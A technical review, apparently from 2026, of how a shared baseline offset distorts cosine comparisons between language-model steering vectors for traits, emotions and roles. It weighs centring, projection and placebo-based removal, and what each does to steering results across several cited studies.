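In a permutation test, the researcher randomly reassigns answers to conditions, rebuilds the vectors, and repeats this many times. The result depends on which answers she allows to swap conditions.

If she shuffles answers only among the traits, each new group mixes evil, lazy and cheerful answers. The trait-specific parts average out, but every group still consists of in-character answers and the baseline of default ones, so each vector is the offset plus noise. If she also shuffles in the default answers, every group, including the baseline, has the same mixture and the offset disappears too.

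With 400 answers per condition, a scatter of 100 and squared lengths of 4 for the offset and for the unrelated specific parts, the expected values are approximately:

| Labels shuffled | Cosine between two vectors | Squared length of a vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 8.5 |
| Among the traits only | 0.94 | 4.5 |
| Among the traits and the baseline | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The cosine is 0.50 both in the original data and after the complete shuffle. In the shuffled data, it comes entirely from the shared baseline error and equals n/(n + n_0). A test based only on cosines would therefore not distinguish the original vectors from the shuffled ones, even though the originals are four times as long. She should also compare lengths or dot products.

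Shuffling among the traits tests whether they differ from one another, and shuffling them with the baseline tests whether they differ from it, but neither test can identify what the traits share.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, shuffled labels in a study of medical exam questions. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each question ten times. Liu sorted the wrong attempts into factual errors, breaks in logic and "overthinking", which covers long wrong answers to questions the model got right at least six times out of ten. The vector for each kind of failure was the mean activation for correct attempts minus the mean for that failure. All three vectors therefore shared the mean for correct attempts, just as trait vectors can share a baseline, except that here the shared mean was added rather than subtracted.

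On average, 88% of each vector's squared length lay along the average of the three, compared with a floor of 33%. The conversion formula in the first step turns this into an average cosine of 0.82, the figure Liu reports. The two numbers therefore shouldn't count as separate evidence.

On Qwen2.5-7B the share averaged 59% but varied widely between vectors. It was 85% for overthinking and 34% for factual errors. The latter is almost exactly the floor, so a vector can evidently have hardly any common component even when the average share is well above the floor.

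For the permutation test, Liu left out the correct attempts and shuffled the failure labels among 6,000 wrong attempts 10,000 times. The share of squared length off the shared axis averaged 37% after shuffling. In the real data it was 12%, lower than in any of the shuffles. Liu concludes that the failures are unusually well aligned with a shared axis.

This shuffle leaves the difference between correct and wrong attempts in every vector, so it can't show what that difference consists of. The direction of the result is also puzzling, because shuffling groups of equal size should make the vectors more alike. It removes the real differences between the group means and leaves the average of those means unchanged. Liu separately reports that the real failure averages were 2.4 times as far apart as shuffled ones. If that ratio applies to the same vectors, the figure after shuffling should be around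 2%, not 37%. The two calculations presumably differ in some other way, and I would not put much weight on the p-value.

Liu's other check, which is more informative, subtracts the factual-error average from the overthinking average. This leaves out the correct attempts and cancels anything that all wrong attempts share equally. The resulting direction still had a cosine of 0.86 with the direction separating correct from wrong attempts, so the two kinds of failure lie at different points along the shared axis. The axis therefore isn't only a constant offset, although part of the 88% could still be constant.

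Liu also built a refusal vector from prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered. Only 0.1% of its squared length lay along the average of the three failure vectors. When Liu added the refusal vector to this average, its share rose to 15% and the overthinking vector's share fell to 67%, although neither vector had changed. Liu suggests that a low share may predict successful steering, since the refusal vector worked and the failure vectors did not. But the refusal vector did not use the correct attempts as its baseline, so we would expect its share to be low whether or not it could steer.

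### Testing the procedure on a planted nuisance

A researcher can check a diagnosis by testing it on vectors with a known flaw. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, using ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. They sorted the example texts into five topics and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. They then measured how much of that topic ended up in each steering vector.

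With the skewed data, vectors centred on the average of all the concepts had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so about 72% of their squared length lay along that direction. Their steering score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the balanced data. Removing the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583, which confirms that the topic had lowered it.

Xenos and colleagues' own method keeps only directions along which the target concept's activations are large relative to those of the other concepts. Without topic labels, it reduced the cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 and scored 0.543.

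Centring would have removed a topic that was equally common in every concept's examples, so the planted topic can't have been a shared offset. To check whether her procedure detects one, the researcher could add a harmless instruction, such as "Mention the weather once", to all her trait prompts but not to the default. Comparing the default prompt with and without the instruction gives the offset's direction and approximate length. The dot products between trait vectors should rise by about the square of that length. Splitting the baseline shouldn't affect this increase, but adding the instruction to the default should remove it. If the procedure misses a planted offset of that size, it would probably miss a natural one too.

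## Removing the offset, and what removal does to cosines

Once researchers have measured an offset, they can remove it from existing vectors with a few lines of arithmetic, but the resulting cosines depend on the method. With the same three vectors, one common method gives every pair a cosine of −0.5 and another gives every pair a cosine of 0.

Suppose the vectors have only four coordinates. The first holds the shared offset, and the other three belong to evil, laziness and cheerfulness:

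- evil = (2, 1, 0, 0)
- lazy = (2, 0, 1, 0)
- cheerful = (2, 0, 0, 1)

The traits are unrelated, and the offset is twice as long as each trait-specific part. Every vector has a squared length of 5 and every pair has a dot product of 4, so all three cosines are 0.8.

### Four methods

Centring across traits takes two steps:

1. Average the k trait vectors to get v̄.
2. Replace each v_i with v_i − v̄.

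Here the average is (2, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and "evil" becomes (0, ⅔, −⅓, −⅓). The other two vectors follow the same pattern. Each centred vector has a squared length of ⅔ and a dot product of −⅓ with each of the others, so the cosines are −0.5. Centring removes the 2, but it also subtracts ⅓ from every trait coordinate of every vector.

Projecting out deletes a direction instead of subtracting a fixed vector:

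1. Take the average vector or the first singular vector, and scale it to length 1. Call it u.
2. Replace each v_i with v_i − (v_i · u)u.

In this example, projecting out gives exactly the same result as centring, because the average and the first singular vector point the same way and all three trait vectors have the same dot product with that direction. In *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, Plisiecki (2026) built a direction for each of 27 emotions in word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers. He then projected the average direction out of all 27 to remove what he calls "generic emotionality".

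A third method estimates the offset from traits outside the comparison:

1. Build vectors for several placebo traits against the same baseline.
2. Average them to get an estimate ŝ of the offset.
3. Subtract ŝ from every trait vector, or project its direction out.

If the offset estimated from the placebos is ŝ = (2, 0, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Their pairwise cosines are 0, which is correct for unrelated traits.

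Subtracting ŝ is the same as switching to a placebo baseline, because (m_i − m_0) − (m_p − m_0) = m_i − m_p, where m_p is the average over the placebo conditions. Both are therefore affected by the placebos' own content and sampling error. Projecting out ŝ requires only its direction, which helps if the placebos produce a weak character effect. If the estimate ŝ is (1, 0, 0, 0), subtraction leaves half of the offset and a cosine of 0.5, while projecting out still gives 0.

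Studies of emotion vectors often use neutral text as the held-out material. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) averages a model's activations over nine stories for each emotion. It then projects out the main components of the activations over 40 neutral stories, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did with neutral dialogues. This may not remove a shared offset. Principal component analysis usually begins by subtracting the mean, so its components describe how the neutral stories differ from one another and may not include an offset that every story shares. In the version that Hollowell used, centring came first and removed anything common to all 171 vectors, so the 18% of variance that the neutral step then removed must have lain along directions in which the emotions differed.

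The last method removes only part of the offset:

1. Choose a fraction β between 0 and 1.
2. Subtract β times whatever one of the other methods would remove.

| β | Cosine after partial centring | Cosine after partly subtracting the placebo estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | −0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.00 |

A researcher could get any cosine between 0.8 and −0.5 by adjusting β, so she should fix β in advance by a rule that doesn't involve the cosines. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* uses such a rule, although it applies β to a model's activations and not to the vectors. For each text, the rule uses no sentiment labels and sets β so that removing the emotion directions changes the activations as much as removing random directions does.

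### When one trait contains more of the offset

Centring and projecting out agreed above only because the three vectors contained equal amounts of the offset. Suppose the traits are still unrelated, but the evil prompt draws the model much further into character than the other two do, so that "evil" is (5, 1, 0, 0).

| Method | Cosine of "evil" and "lazy" | Cosine of "lazy" and "cheerful" |
|---|---|---|
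| None | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Centring | −0.84 | 0.40 |
| Projecting out the average | −0.54 | −0.42 |
| Projecting out the first singular vector | −0.66 | −0.14 |
| Subtracting a placebo estimate of (2, 0, 0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Projecting out the placebo direction | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The average now has a first coordinate of 3. Centring subtracts that 3 from each vector's first coordinate, which leaves +2 for "evil" and −1 for each of the other two. As a result, "evil" looks nearly opposite to "lazy", and "lazy" looks mildly similar to "cheerful". The order of the pairs has also reversed, since "evil" and "lazy" had the higher cosine before centring.

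Centring subtracts the same vector from every trait vector, so the difference between any two of them doesn't change, and "evil" still has 3 more of the offset than "lazy". Projecting out removes more from the vectors that contain more of the offset. Here it removes 1.64 times the average vector from "evil" and 0.68 times it from each of the others, which deletes almost all of the difference along the shared direction.

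Whether to delete that difference depends on what it represents. If the shared direction represents distance from the assistant, it may be useful to know that the evil prompt moves the model further along that direction. Projecting out the placebo direction can even make two different conditions identical. For example, a half-hearted evil character at (2, 1, 0, 0) and a wholehearted one at (5, 1, 0, 0) both become (0, 1, 0, 0).

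Projecting out the average has a less obvious drawback, because the average contains a little of every trait. The "evil" vector becomes (0.07, 0.45, −0.55, −0.55), which points away from laziness and cheerfulness more strongly than it points towards evil. Projecting out the first singular vector instead gives (0, 0.24, −0.30, −0.30), which has the same problem. The result also depends on the baseline, since a different baseline changes the direction of the average, whereas centred vectors are the same for every baseline.

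After subtraction, "evil" is (3, 1, 0, 0), so 90% of its squared length is still offset. Its cosines in the placebo rows are 0 only because the other two vectors have no offset left. If "lazy" had also started with an offset of 5 instead of 2, its cosine with "evil" would be 0.9.

### The negative cosine that centring forces

Centring gave −0.5 in the first example because the centred vectors add up to zero. Write w_i for v_i − v̄. The squared length of their sum is then also zero, and multiplying it out gives

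0 = |w_1 + … + w_k|² = Σ |w_i|² + Σ w_i · w_j

where the last sum runs over all ordered pairs of different traits. There are k(k − 1) such pairs. If every w_i has length L, the equation becomes

0 = kL² + k(k − 1)L² × (average cosine)

so the average cosine is −1/(k − 1), whatever the traits are.

| Number of traits, k | Average cosine after centring |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.20 |
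| 8 | −0.14 |
| 50 | −0.02 |
| 171 | −0.006 |

With only two traits, the cosine after centring doesn't show how similar they are. Centring the vectors for "evil" and "lazy" on their average makes them exact opposites, and it would do the same to "evil" and "wicked".

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proves the identity in passing and calls it an accounting identity. In image classifiers, the average activations for each class tend to spread out until they are equally far apart, which gives every pair a cosine of −1/(k − 1). Researchers looking for the same arrangement in language models had treated an average cosine near that value as evidence of it. Centring produces this average by itself, so Abrahao withdraws such evidence from his own earlier work. He recommends looking at how widely the individual cosines spread around the average.

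When the lengths differ, the cosines need not average exactly −1/(k − 1), but the dot products still average −1/(k − 1) times the mean squared length. Projecting out the average vector gives the same identity. It removes a different multiple of v̄ from each vector, but the multiples average 1, so the results still sum to zero. A held-out estimate imposes no such constraint because it doesn't come from the vectors under comparison.

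Leaving the target trait out of the average, so that "evil" is compared only with "lazy" and "cheerful", just makes each centred vector k/(k − 1) times as long, so the cosines don't change. In the first example, subtracting the average of "lazy" and "cheerful" from "evil" gives (0, 1, −½, −½), which is 1.5 times the centred vector. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* leaves out the target emotion in this way and notes that its eight vectors add up to zero and so span at most seven dimensions. For this reason, the random directions used for comparison also span seven.

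The same constraint arises in psychological questionnaires that make people rank statements instead of rating them, so a higher score on one trait means a lower score on another. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* lists the consequences, including that the k scales have an average correlation of −1/(k − 1) and that their covariances with any outside measure must add up to zero.

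The dot products of centred trait vectors with any other vector add up to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. Suppose a researcher has fifty trait vectors that all point away from a refusal direction, some more strongly than others. After she centres them, some will point towards it. Those traits are only less opposed to refusal than the average trait, but someone reading a chart of the centred values could conclude that they make the model refuse more. This mistake is especially likely when all the traits on the list are faults.

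### The warning from brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers debated this step long before anyone built trait vectors. For each kind of stimulus, they record a pattern of responses across many small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels. Some voxels respond strongly to every stimulus, which makes the patterns look alike, so many researchers used to subtract the average pattern across stimuli. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) argue that researchers usually shouldn't subtract it.

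Their example is a simulated brain region with 100 voxels and two kinds of stimulus, faces and houses. The recordings form two sets, one from even runs and one from odd runs. The pattern for faces is fairly reproducible, with a correlation of 0.7 between the two sets. All the other correlations are 0.3, because every stimulus evokes a common pattern. Houses evoke nothing beyond that common pattern.

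Garrido and colleagues then subtracted the average of the two patterns within each set. This made faces and houses perfectly anticorrelated within a set, as it would any two conditions. Between sets, the correlation for faces fell, and the correlation for houses ended at the same value. If all the patterns have equal variance, the study's settings imply that this value is about 0.29 and that the correlation between faces in one set and houses in the other is about −0.29.

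After the correction, the house pattern is the face pattern with its sign reversed, so its apparent reliability comes from the faces. A researcher who saw only the corrected numbers might wrongly conclude that the simulated region responds to houses as reliably as to faces, and in an opposite way. Garrido and colleagues trace the problem to the average, which is a poor estimate of the common pattern because it also contains what is specific to each condition. Likewise, the ⅓s in the average of the three trait vectors come from what is specific to each trait.

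They conclude that corrected correlations can still show whether two conditions differ. Patterns for the same stimulus correlate more strongly than patterns for different stimuli, both before and after the subtraction. But the corrected values no longer measure how similar two patterns are or how reproducible either one is, and a negative value is not evidence of opposing responses. The subtraction can also change which pairs rank as most similar, especially if some conditions have much larger variances than others, as happened to "evil" and "lazy" above.

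They advise skipping the subtraction and working with the original data. They allow exceptions, such as when all the conditions are extremely alike or when researchers want to compare correlations between brain regions. For those cases they recommend the random-effects correction of Diedrichsen and colleagues.

Neuroscientists have a related dispute about whether to subtract the average signal over the whole brain from recordings of people at rest. *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression for resting state functional connectivity* agrees that this step forces the values to average to zero and can create negative correlations in simulated data that had none. It adds that the mathematics doesn't determine which locations will be negatively correlated, or whether they will be the same in every person. A negative cosine between two trait vectors is likewise more interesting if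 it is well below −1/(k − 1) and recurs with different questions and lists of traits.

Removing the average signal is riskier still when comparing two groups. *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons* describes a simulation of three brain patches in two groups of people. The groups differed only in that patches 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.5 in the second group. After the researchers removed the average signal, the groups differed in the correlation between every pair of patches.

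Centring could easily mislead someone comparing trait vectors before and after further training. Suppose the trait-specific parts of "evil", "lazy" and "cheerful" start out orthogonal and equally long, so their centred cosines are all −0.5. Training then raises the true cosine between "evil" and "lazy" to 0.5 and changes nothing else. After centring, the cosine between "evil" and "lazy" is −0.13, and "cheerful" has a cosine of −0.66 with each of them. Someone comparing the centred cosines might wrongly conclude that training had also made the model treat cheerfulness as more opposed to evil.

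### The case for removing it anyway

Keeping the original data is good advice when the original correlations are meaningful. They are often less meaningful for trait vectors, because the raw cosine depends on a baseline the researcher chose. Garrido and colleagues also allow an exception for extremely similar conditions, and it applies fairly often here, since vectors for different roles or theories can have cosines of 0.8 or more.

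A method can also score well for the wrong reason if the offset isn't removed. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines claims that certain sparse autoencoders learn nearly the same features each time they are trained. It groups activations into clusters and measures the average cosine between cluster centres.

| Model | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m (language) | 0.362 | 0.002 |
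| DinoV2 (images) | 0.298 | −0.001 |

Centring is a good idea because, without it, a method that merely keeps its features near the average activation would look more stable, whether or not it had learned anything useful. The paper also describes the values near zero as consistent with centres that spread evenly in all directions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, by Abrahao's identity, centring many vectors of similar length brings their average cosine close to zero however they are arranged.

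Sampedro Mazon and colleagues centred the vectors for six occupations, some chosen to be hard to separate, including a lawyer who handles mergers and a professor of corporate law. Centring widened the angle between those two from 50.5° to 78.1° (cosine 0.64 to 0.21) at the middle of the three layers they used on Qwen, and from 37.1° to 75.5° (cosine 0.80 to 0.25) on Llama. The two legal roles are still more similar than the average pair, which has a cosine of around −0.2 after centring with six traits.

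For each of the six roles, they also built one vector from questions in the role's field and another from questions outside it (for the lawyer, legal and non-legal questions), and tested whether one could be matched to the other. The figures below are averages at a sampling temperature of 1.0, the highest they used on both models.

| Cosine between vectors from different questions | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
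|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same role | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Different roles | 0.37 | −0.11 | 0.55 | −0.07 |

The gap between the two rows widened on both models. The Llama cashier's vector from questions outside the role's field matched the right role in only 20% of repeated extractions before centring, and in all of them after. Here, centring preserved the distinctions between roles and made one of them much easier to detect.

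If each group of six vectors is centred on its own average and the vectors have equal lengths, the identity predicts that the second row will average minus one fifth of the same-role cosine, which is −0.14 for Qwen and −0.11 for Llama. The measured values are slightly closer to zero, so their negative sign doesn't show that the roles are opposed.

A drawback of removing the offset is that two vectors for the same role agree less, as the first row shows. Part of their agreement came from the shared offset, and noise makes up a larger share of what remains. On Llama, cosines between repeated extractions of the same role fell from 0.91–0.95 to 0.77–0.86. Removal can also weaken steering, although on Qwen the role-specific remainder kept most of the effect.

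A researcher can centre her vectors to test whether the model distinguishes evil from laziness, or whether "evil" is closer to "lazy" than a typical pair of vectors are to each other. The second test is reliable only if the vectors contain similar amounts of the offset. To claim that evil and cheerfulness are opposites, she needs a negative cosine that centring could not have produced, such as one that remains after she subtracts an offset estimated from placebos.

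### What to report

Since each correction can change the sign of a cosine, readers need enough information to undo it or try another. Hollowell kept the raw emotion vectors alongside the cleaned ones and reported where the choice between them mattered. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* runs its tests on both versions. For a set of trait vectors, a report should include:

- the raw cosines and the corrected ones, for every pair and not only as averages
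- the number of traits, k, and the value of −1/(k − 1) if the correction used the traits' own average
- the full list of traits, because adding or dropping one changes every centred vector
- the baseline prompt, word for word, and the number of answers behind each average
- the method of removal, including any placebo prompts and the value of β
- the length of each vector before and after removal, and its dot product with the estimated offset

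For the first example, the main results would fit in a short table:

| Three traits, default baseline | "Evil" and "lazy" | "Evil" and "cheerful" | "Lazy" and "cheerful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Centred (−0.50 expected on average) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Placebo estimate subtracted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

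## What the shared part does when models are steered

Removing the offset changes the cosines in a way that can be calculated, but its effect on steering has to be tested experimentally. A model steered with an "evil" vector minus its offset might behave as badly as before, worse, or hardly badly at all. Several studies from 2026 have tried something like this, and their results seem to conflict.

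### Injecting the two parts separately

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues ran the most direct test, on their vectors for six occupations: administrative assistant, athlete, cashier, mergers lawyer, law professor and general professor. The vectors' shared fractions were 36–76% on Qwen and 65–84% on Llama. They split each Qwen vector into its shared and role-specific parts and injected one part at a time while the model answered 90 questions per role, with no role prompt. An answer again counted as a success if it was coherent and fully in role. Without steering, 9% of answers succeeded.

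| Injected into Qwen | Gain in success rate (percentage points) | Range across roles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | +22.8 | – |
| Role-specific part | +16.9 | +3.3 to +50.0 |
| Shared part | +4.4 | At most +8.9 |
| Random direction | +2.4 | – |

Steering with the whole vector made answers easier to match to their roles, so the gain was not just a general change of style. A judge guessing which of the six roles an answer came from was right for 36.9% of steered answers and 17.0% of unsteered ones, where chance is 16.7%.

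The shared part used for steering was about 14% longer on average than the role-specific part, so a smaller dose can't explain its weak effect. We would expect this difference if each part kept the length it had within the whole vector, given a typical shared fraction of about 57%. In that case, the role-specific part was only two thirds as long as the whole vector but still produced three quarters of the gain. Scaled up to the whole vector's length, it might have matched the whole vector's gain, or it might have made the answers less coherent.

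The separate gains add up to 21.3 points, close to the whole vector's 22.8. The 1.5-point gap is well within the uncertainty, since the 95% interval for the whole vector alone runs from 18.5 to 27.0. If the role-specific part worked only once the shared part had put the model into character, the whole vector should have produced a far larger gain than the sum.

However, the shared part was bound to score low on this test. The judge gave credit only for the intended role, and a direction found in all six vectors can't make the model sound like a cashier rather than a law professor. The shared part is built like the Assistant Axis with the sign reversed, so it may have changed things that the scoring guides don't reward, such as who the model claims to be. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used only harmless roles and did not test for harmful behaviour.

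They don't identify what the shared part represents, though they think it fits a general shift that comes with adopting any role. They rule out only answer length and the formatting request as explanations. On Qwen, it may partly represent the missing identity line, which would add to the vector's length without doing anything useful.

The figures above all come from one model at one sampling temperature. On Llama, even the whole vectors raised the success rate by only 7.0 points when the model always chose its most likely next token, and made no detectable difference at the two higher temperatures. In a wider search over layers and strengths, steering raised the average role score above the unsteered level in 37 of 70 combinations on Qwen and in none of 103 on Llama.

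Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did not find out why steering failed on Llama. They suggest the problem may lie in their own setup, because Chen and colleagues steered the same Llama model successfully with two-sided contrasts. Llama's larger offset probably isn't the cause. It leaves the role-specific part only about half as long as the whole vector, but a higher strength should compensate for that, and the French vector, which came from a different kind of contrast, failed on Llama too.

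### Removing the shared part by degrees

Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, removed the shared part in stages and found that the best amount to remove differed between vectors. Kuli used Moshi, an open speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli ran recordings by ten speakers through Moshi as though it were producing them, and averaged its activations over 800 clips for each of four emotions: anger, happiness, sadness and surprise. Kuli then subtracted the average for neutral recordings from each emotion's average, so all four vectors had the same baseline.

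Kuli then steered Moshi while it spoke emotionally neutral sentences and used a classifier to score the emotion in its voice. Steering towards happiness and sadness worked, but steering towards anger or surprise produced speech that scored higher for happiness than for the intended emotion.

Similarities between the vectors help explain this. When Kuli built them from separate groups of five speakers, the cosine between anger and surprise was 0.60, nearly as high as the 0.65 between the two groups' anger vectors. Happiness and surprise were just as hard to tell apart, while sadness was clearly distinct.

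The cosines between emotions were higher still when both vectors came from all ten speakers. Kuli attributes roughly a third of that similarity to the shared speakers. This comparison is much like splitting the baseline sample by question, except that the split is by speaker. It also shows that even 800 clips per emotion can leave a large shared error if they come from only ten people.

Kuli used the first singular vector of the four emotion vectors as the shared direction. It accounted for 61–64% of their total squared length, compared with 25% for four unrelated vectors. At layer 24, its cosine with the anger, happiness and surprise vectors was 0.89 to 0.94, but its cosine with the sadness vector had an absolute value of only 0.245. Kuli kept different fractions of each vector's component along this direction, rescaled the result to the same length, and steered Moshi through 240 sentences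 per setting. The table gives the classifier's average score for the intended emotion.

| Fraction of the shared component kept | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.503 | 0.647 | 0.139 |
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.510 | 0.644 | 0.044 |
| 0.25 | 0.119 | 0.534 | 0.658 | 0.043 |
| 0 | 0.016 | 0.205 | 0.701 | 0.031 |
| Real recordings, for comparison | 0.717 | 0.633 | 0.448 | 0.458 |

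Removing half of the shared component improved steering toward anger. The anger score rose by more than half, the competing happiness score fell from 0.334 to 0.162, and the words became easier to recognise. Removing all of it nearly eliminated the effect, leaving an anger score of 0.016. Kuli describes this as below the unsteered rate, but the paper reports a score of 0.001 for anger in unsteered speech. The sadness score hardly changed, as expected given how little of the shared direction the sadness vector contains.

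Surprise got worse at every step, and Kuli does not explain why. Moshi's limits are probably not the main reason, because when Kuli had Moshi reproduce real recordings of surprised speech, the output kept 77% of the classifier's score, compared with 40% for anger.

Removing half of the shared direction still leaves much of it in place. At layer 24, it accounts for 79–88% of the squared length of the three similar vectors, and after halving and rescaling, it still accounts for roughly half to two thirds. Removing all of it leaves only 12–21% of the squared length, so rescaling stretches the remainder to two or three times its original length, including anything in it that is specific to the ten speakers. Full removal also changed the cosine between anger and happiness from 0.69 to −0.56, close to the −0.5 that this kind of removal forces on three equally similar vectors.

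Kuli concludes that the shared direction carries what makes angry speech sound angry. This is plausible, because anger, happiness and surprise are all energetic emotions and probably share more than a baseline. But Kuli did not inject the shared direction by itself, and a remainder that was mostly noise would have failed in the same way. The study covers only one model and used no human listeners, so the benefit of removing half needs confirmation on other sentences and speakers.

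### Overlap that does not come from a baseline

Vectors can overlap without a shared baseline, and removing that kind of overlap can also weaken steering. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied three components of supportive replies to people in distress: emotional reactions (expressing warmth or concern), interpretations (showing understanding of the person's situation) and explorations (asking about it). For each component, they subtracted the mean activation over replies that lacked it from the mean over replies that had it.

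These vectors don't share a baseline, and some of the cosines between them were negative. On Llama 3.1 8B, the interpretations vector had a cosine of −0.29 with reactions and −0.45 with explorations. A shared offset raises cosines, so it can't explain these negative values.

Ha and colleagues removed from each vector everything that the other two could account for, restored its original length, and steered Llama with the remainder. A classifier scored the replies from 0 to 2 for each component.

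| Component | Squared length removed | Effect of the original vector | Effect of the remainder | Effect retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 9% | +0.080 | +0.105 | 131% |
| Explorations | 20% | +0.570 | +0.480 | 84% |
| Interpretations | 27% | +0.320 | +0.160 | 50% |

The 131% for reactions is a ratio of two small numbers, and Ha and colleagues sensibly read it as no change. The 84% for exploration may also reflect no change. When they repeated the original exploration steering with different random seeds for generating the replies, its effect ranged from 0.42 to 0.57, and the remainder's effect of 0.48 falls within that range. Only the drop for interpretations clearly exceeds this kind of variation.

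That drop may come from a trade-off between the components. Steering *against* explorations raised the interpretation score by 0.32, the same amount as steering towards interpretations did. A reply that asks fewer questions may have more room for interpretation. Since the overlap was negative, part of the interpretation vector pointed away from asking questions, and removing that part would weaken the vector's effect.

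The choice of example replies also contributed to the overlap. Ha and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from examples in which the high and low groups had identical scores on the other two components. The negative cosines shrank from about −0.4 to about −0.13, while the interpretation vector's effect hardly changed (from +0.29 to +0.27). Balancing the examples removed most of the overlap without the loss of effect caused by removing it from the finished vectors. This was a single run on one model, but it suggests fixing the data before altering the vectors.

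Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, removed a component even more closely tied to the target behaviour. They built vectors for 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, sounding angry or refusing to answer. The most effective vectors came from activations at the last token before the model would begin the behaviour, which the paper calls the execution boundary. Vectors built from text that already showed the behaviour were less effective. Ye and colleagues took a direction from the execution boundary and projected it out of these less effective vectors.

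| Model | Prompt and answer, before | Prompt and answer, after | Answer only, before | Answer only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.521 | 0.305 | 0.281 | 0.208 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.231 | 0.149 | 0.119 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.527 | 0.334 | 0.193 | 0.123 |

When Ye and colleagues removed the execution direction from steering vectors, a smaller proportion of answers showed the target behaviour and remained readable on every model. But they built a separate execution direction for each target, so it is shared by two ways of building a "cat" vector, not by the vectors for cats and refusal. Removing it takes away much of what the vector is meant to add, so the result doesn't show that steering needs an offset shared across traits.

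### Context that only takes up room

The same study found a common component that vectors work better without. A typical prompt from Ye and colleagues contained an instruction to talk about dogs, three examples, and a new question whose answer broke off just before the word "dog". The activation at that point reflects the upcoming word, but also the question and the unfinished answer. They therefore subtracted the activation for a prompt containing only the question and unfinished answer.

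| Model | Nothing subtracted | Contrasting prompts subtracted | Matching question and unfinished answer subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

The best-performing baseline here has no instruction, so it resembles a default prompt. The contrasting prompts had their own instructions and examples without the target, so subtracting them should cancel more of the general effect of being instructed. This evidence suggests that a vector can retain that effect and still steer very well.

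These results are not enough to conclude that the general effect helps. The two baselines also differ in how closely they match the question and the start of the answer, and with only 16 prompts per target, a poor match could add a lot of noise. The scores are somewhat inflated because each is the best over a range of layers and strengths.

In their study of teacher and student models, Blank and colleagues centred the vectors across traits only when matching teachers with students. They used the uncentred vectors to steer the models and to remove directions from them. Replacing the student's component along its own vector with the original model's component removed over half of the trait-related behaviour.

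Their results therefore show that the whole vector affects behaviour and that its trait-specific part identifies the trait, but they don't show how much of the behaviour each part causes. They also trained one student on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. The change in the student's activations had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the trait vectors, so generic training on numbers explains little of the match between teachers and students.

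### Why the results differ

A shared part could be inert context, such as a missing identity line. It could be a switch that the trait needs, for example if a model can't act evil until it starts to play a character. Or it could be real content that the traits have in common, as energy might be for anger and surprise. These possibilities predict different results when a researcher injects each part at the length it has inside the whole vector:

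| The shared part is | Shared part alone | Trait-specific part alone | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert context | No more effect than a random direction | The full effect | The same as the trait-specific part |
| A switch | A character with no particular trait | Little effect | Far more than the two effects added together |
| Common content | Some of what all the traits share | Part of the effect | Roughly the two effects added together |

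The occupation vectors come closest to the first row, at least for how well the model expresses a role. Kuli's results for anger suggest common content, but Kuli never tested the shared direction alone, so a switch could also explain them. In the empathy study, the overlap seems to come from a trade-off between components and the choice of examples. None of these experiments clearly shows a switch.

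To test whether the shared part acts as a switch that puts the model in character, a researcher could prompt the model to play a coffee lover or a stamp collector, then add only the trait-specific part of "evil". If this steers the model toward evil but adding the same part under the default prompt does not, the model probably needs to be in character first.

Differences in dose also make the studies hard to compare. Suppose the shared fraction is 0.8 and the shared part is inert. The trait-specific part is then only √0.2, or 0.45, times as long as the whole vector. Removing the shared part and rescaling the rest to the whole vector's length makes the trait-specific part 2.2 times stronger, which may improve steering or damage the text. Kuli and Ha and colleagues rescaled it, whereas Sampedro Mazon and colleagues apparently did not. Researchers should test the trait-specific part at both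 lengths.

### Which vector to use

The choice depends mainly on what the vector is for.

| Purpose | Vector | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing traits | Trait vectors with the offset removed | The cosines before removal, and the average that the method forces |
| Monitoring for any departure from normal behaviour | The shared offset itself | False alarms in ordinary conversations |
| Monitoring for one trait | The trait-specific part, with a separate reading along the offset | False alarms when the model plays harmless characters |
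| Steering to reproduce a prompt's whole effect | The whole vector | The model's behaviour under the actual prompt |
| Steering towards one trait | The whole vector at first, then versions with less of the offset | The trait, other traits and coherence, on new questions |

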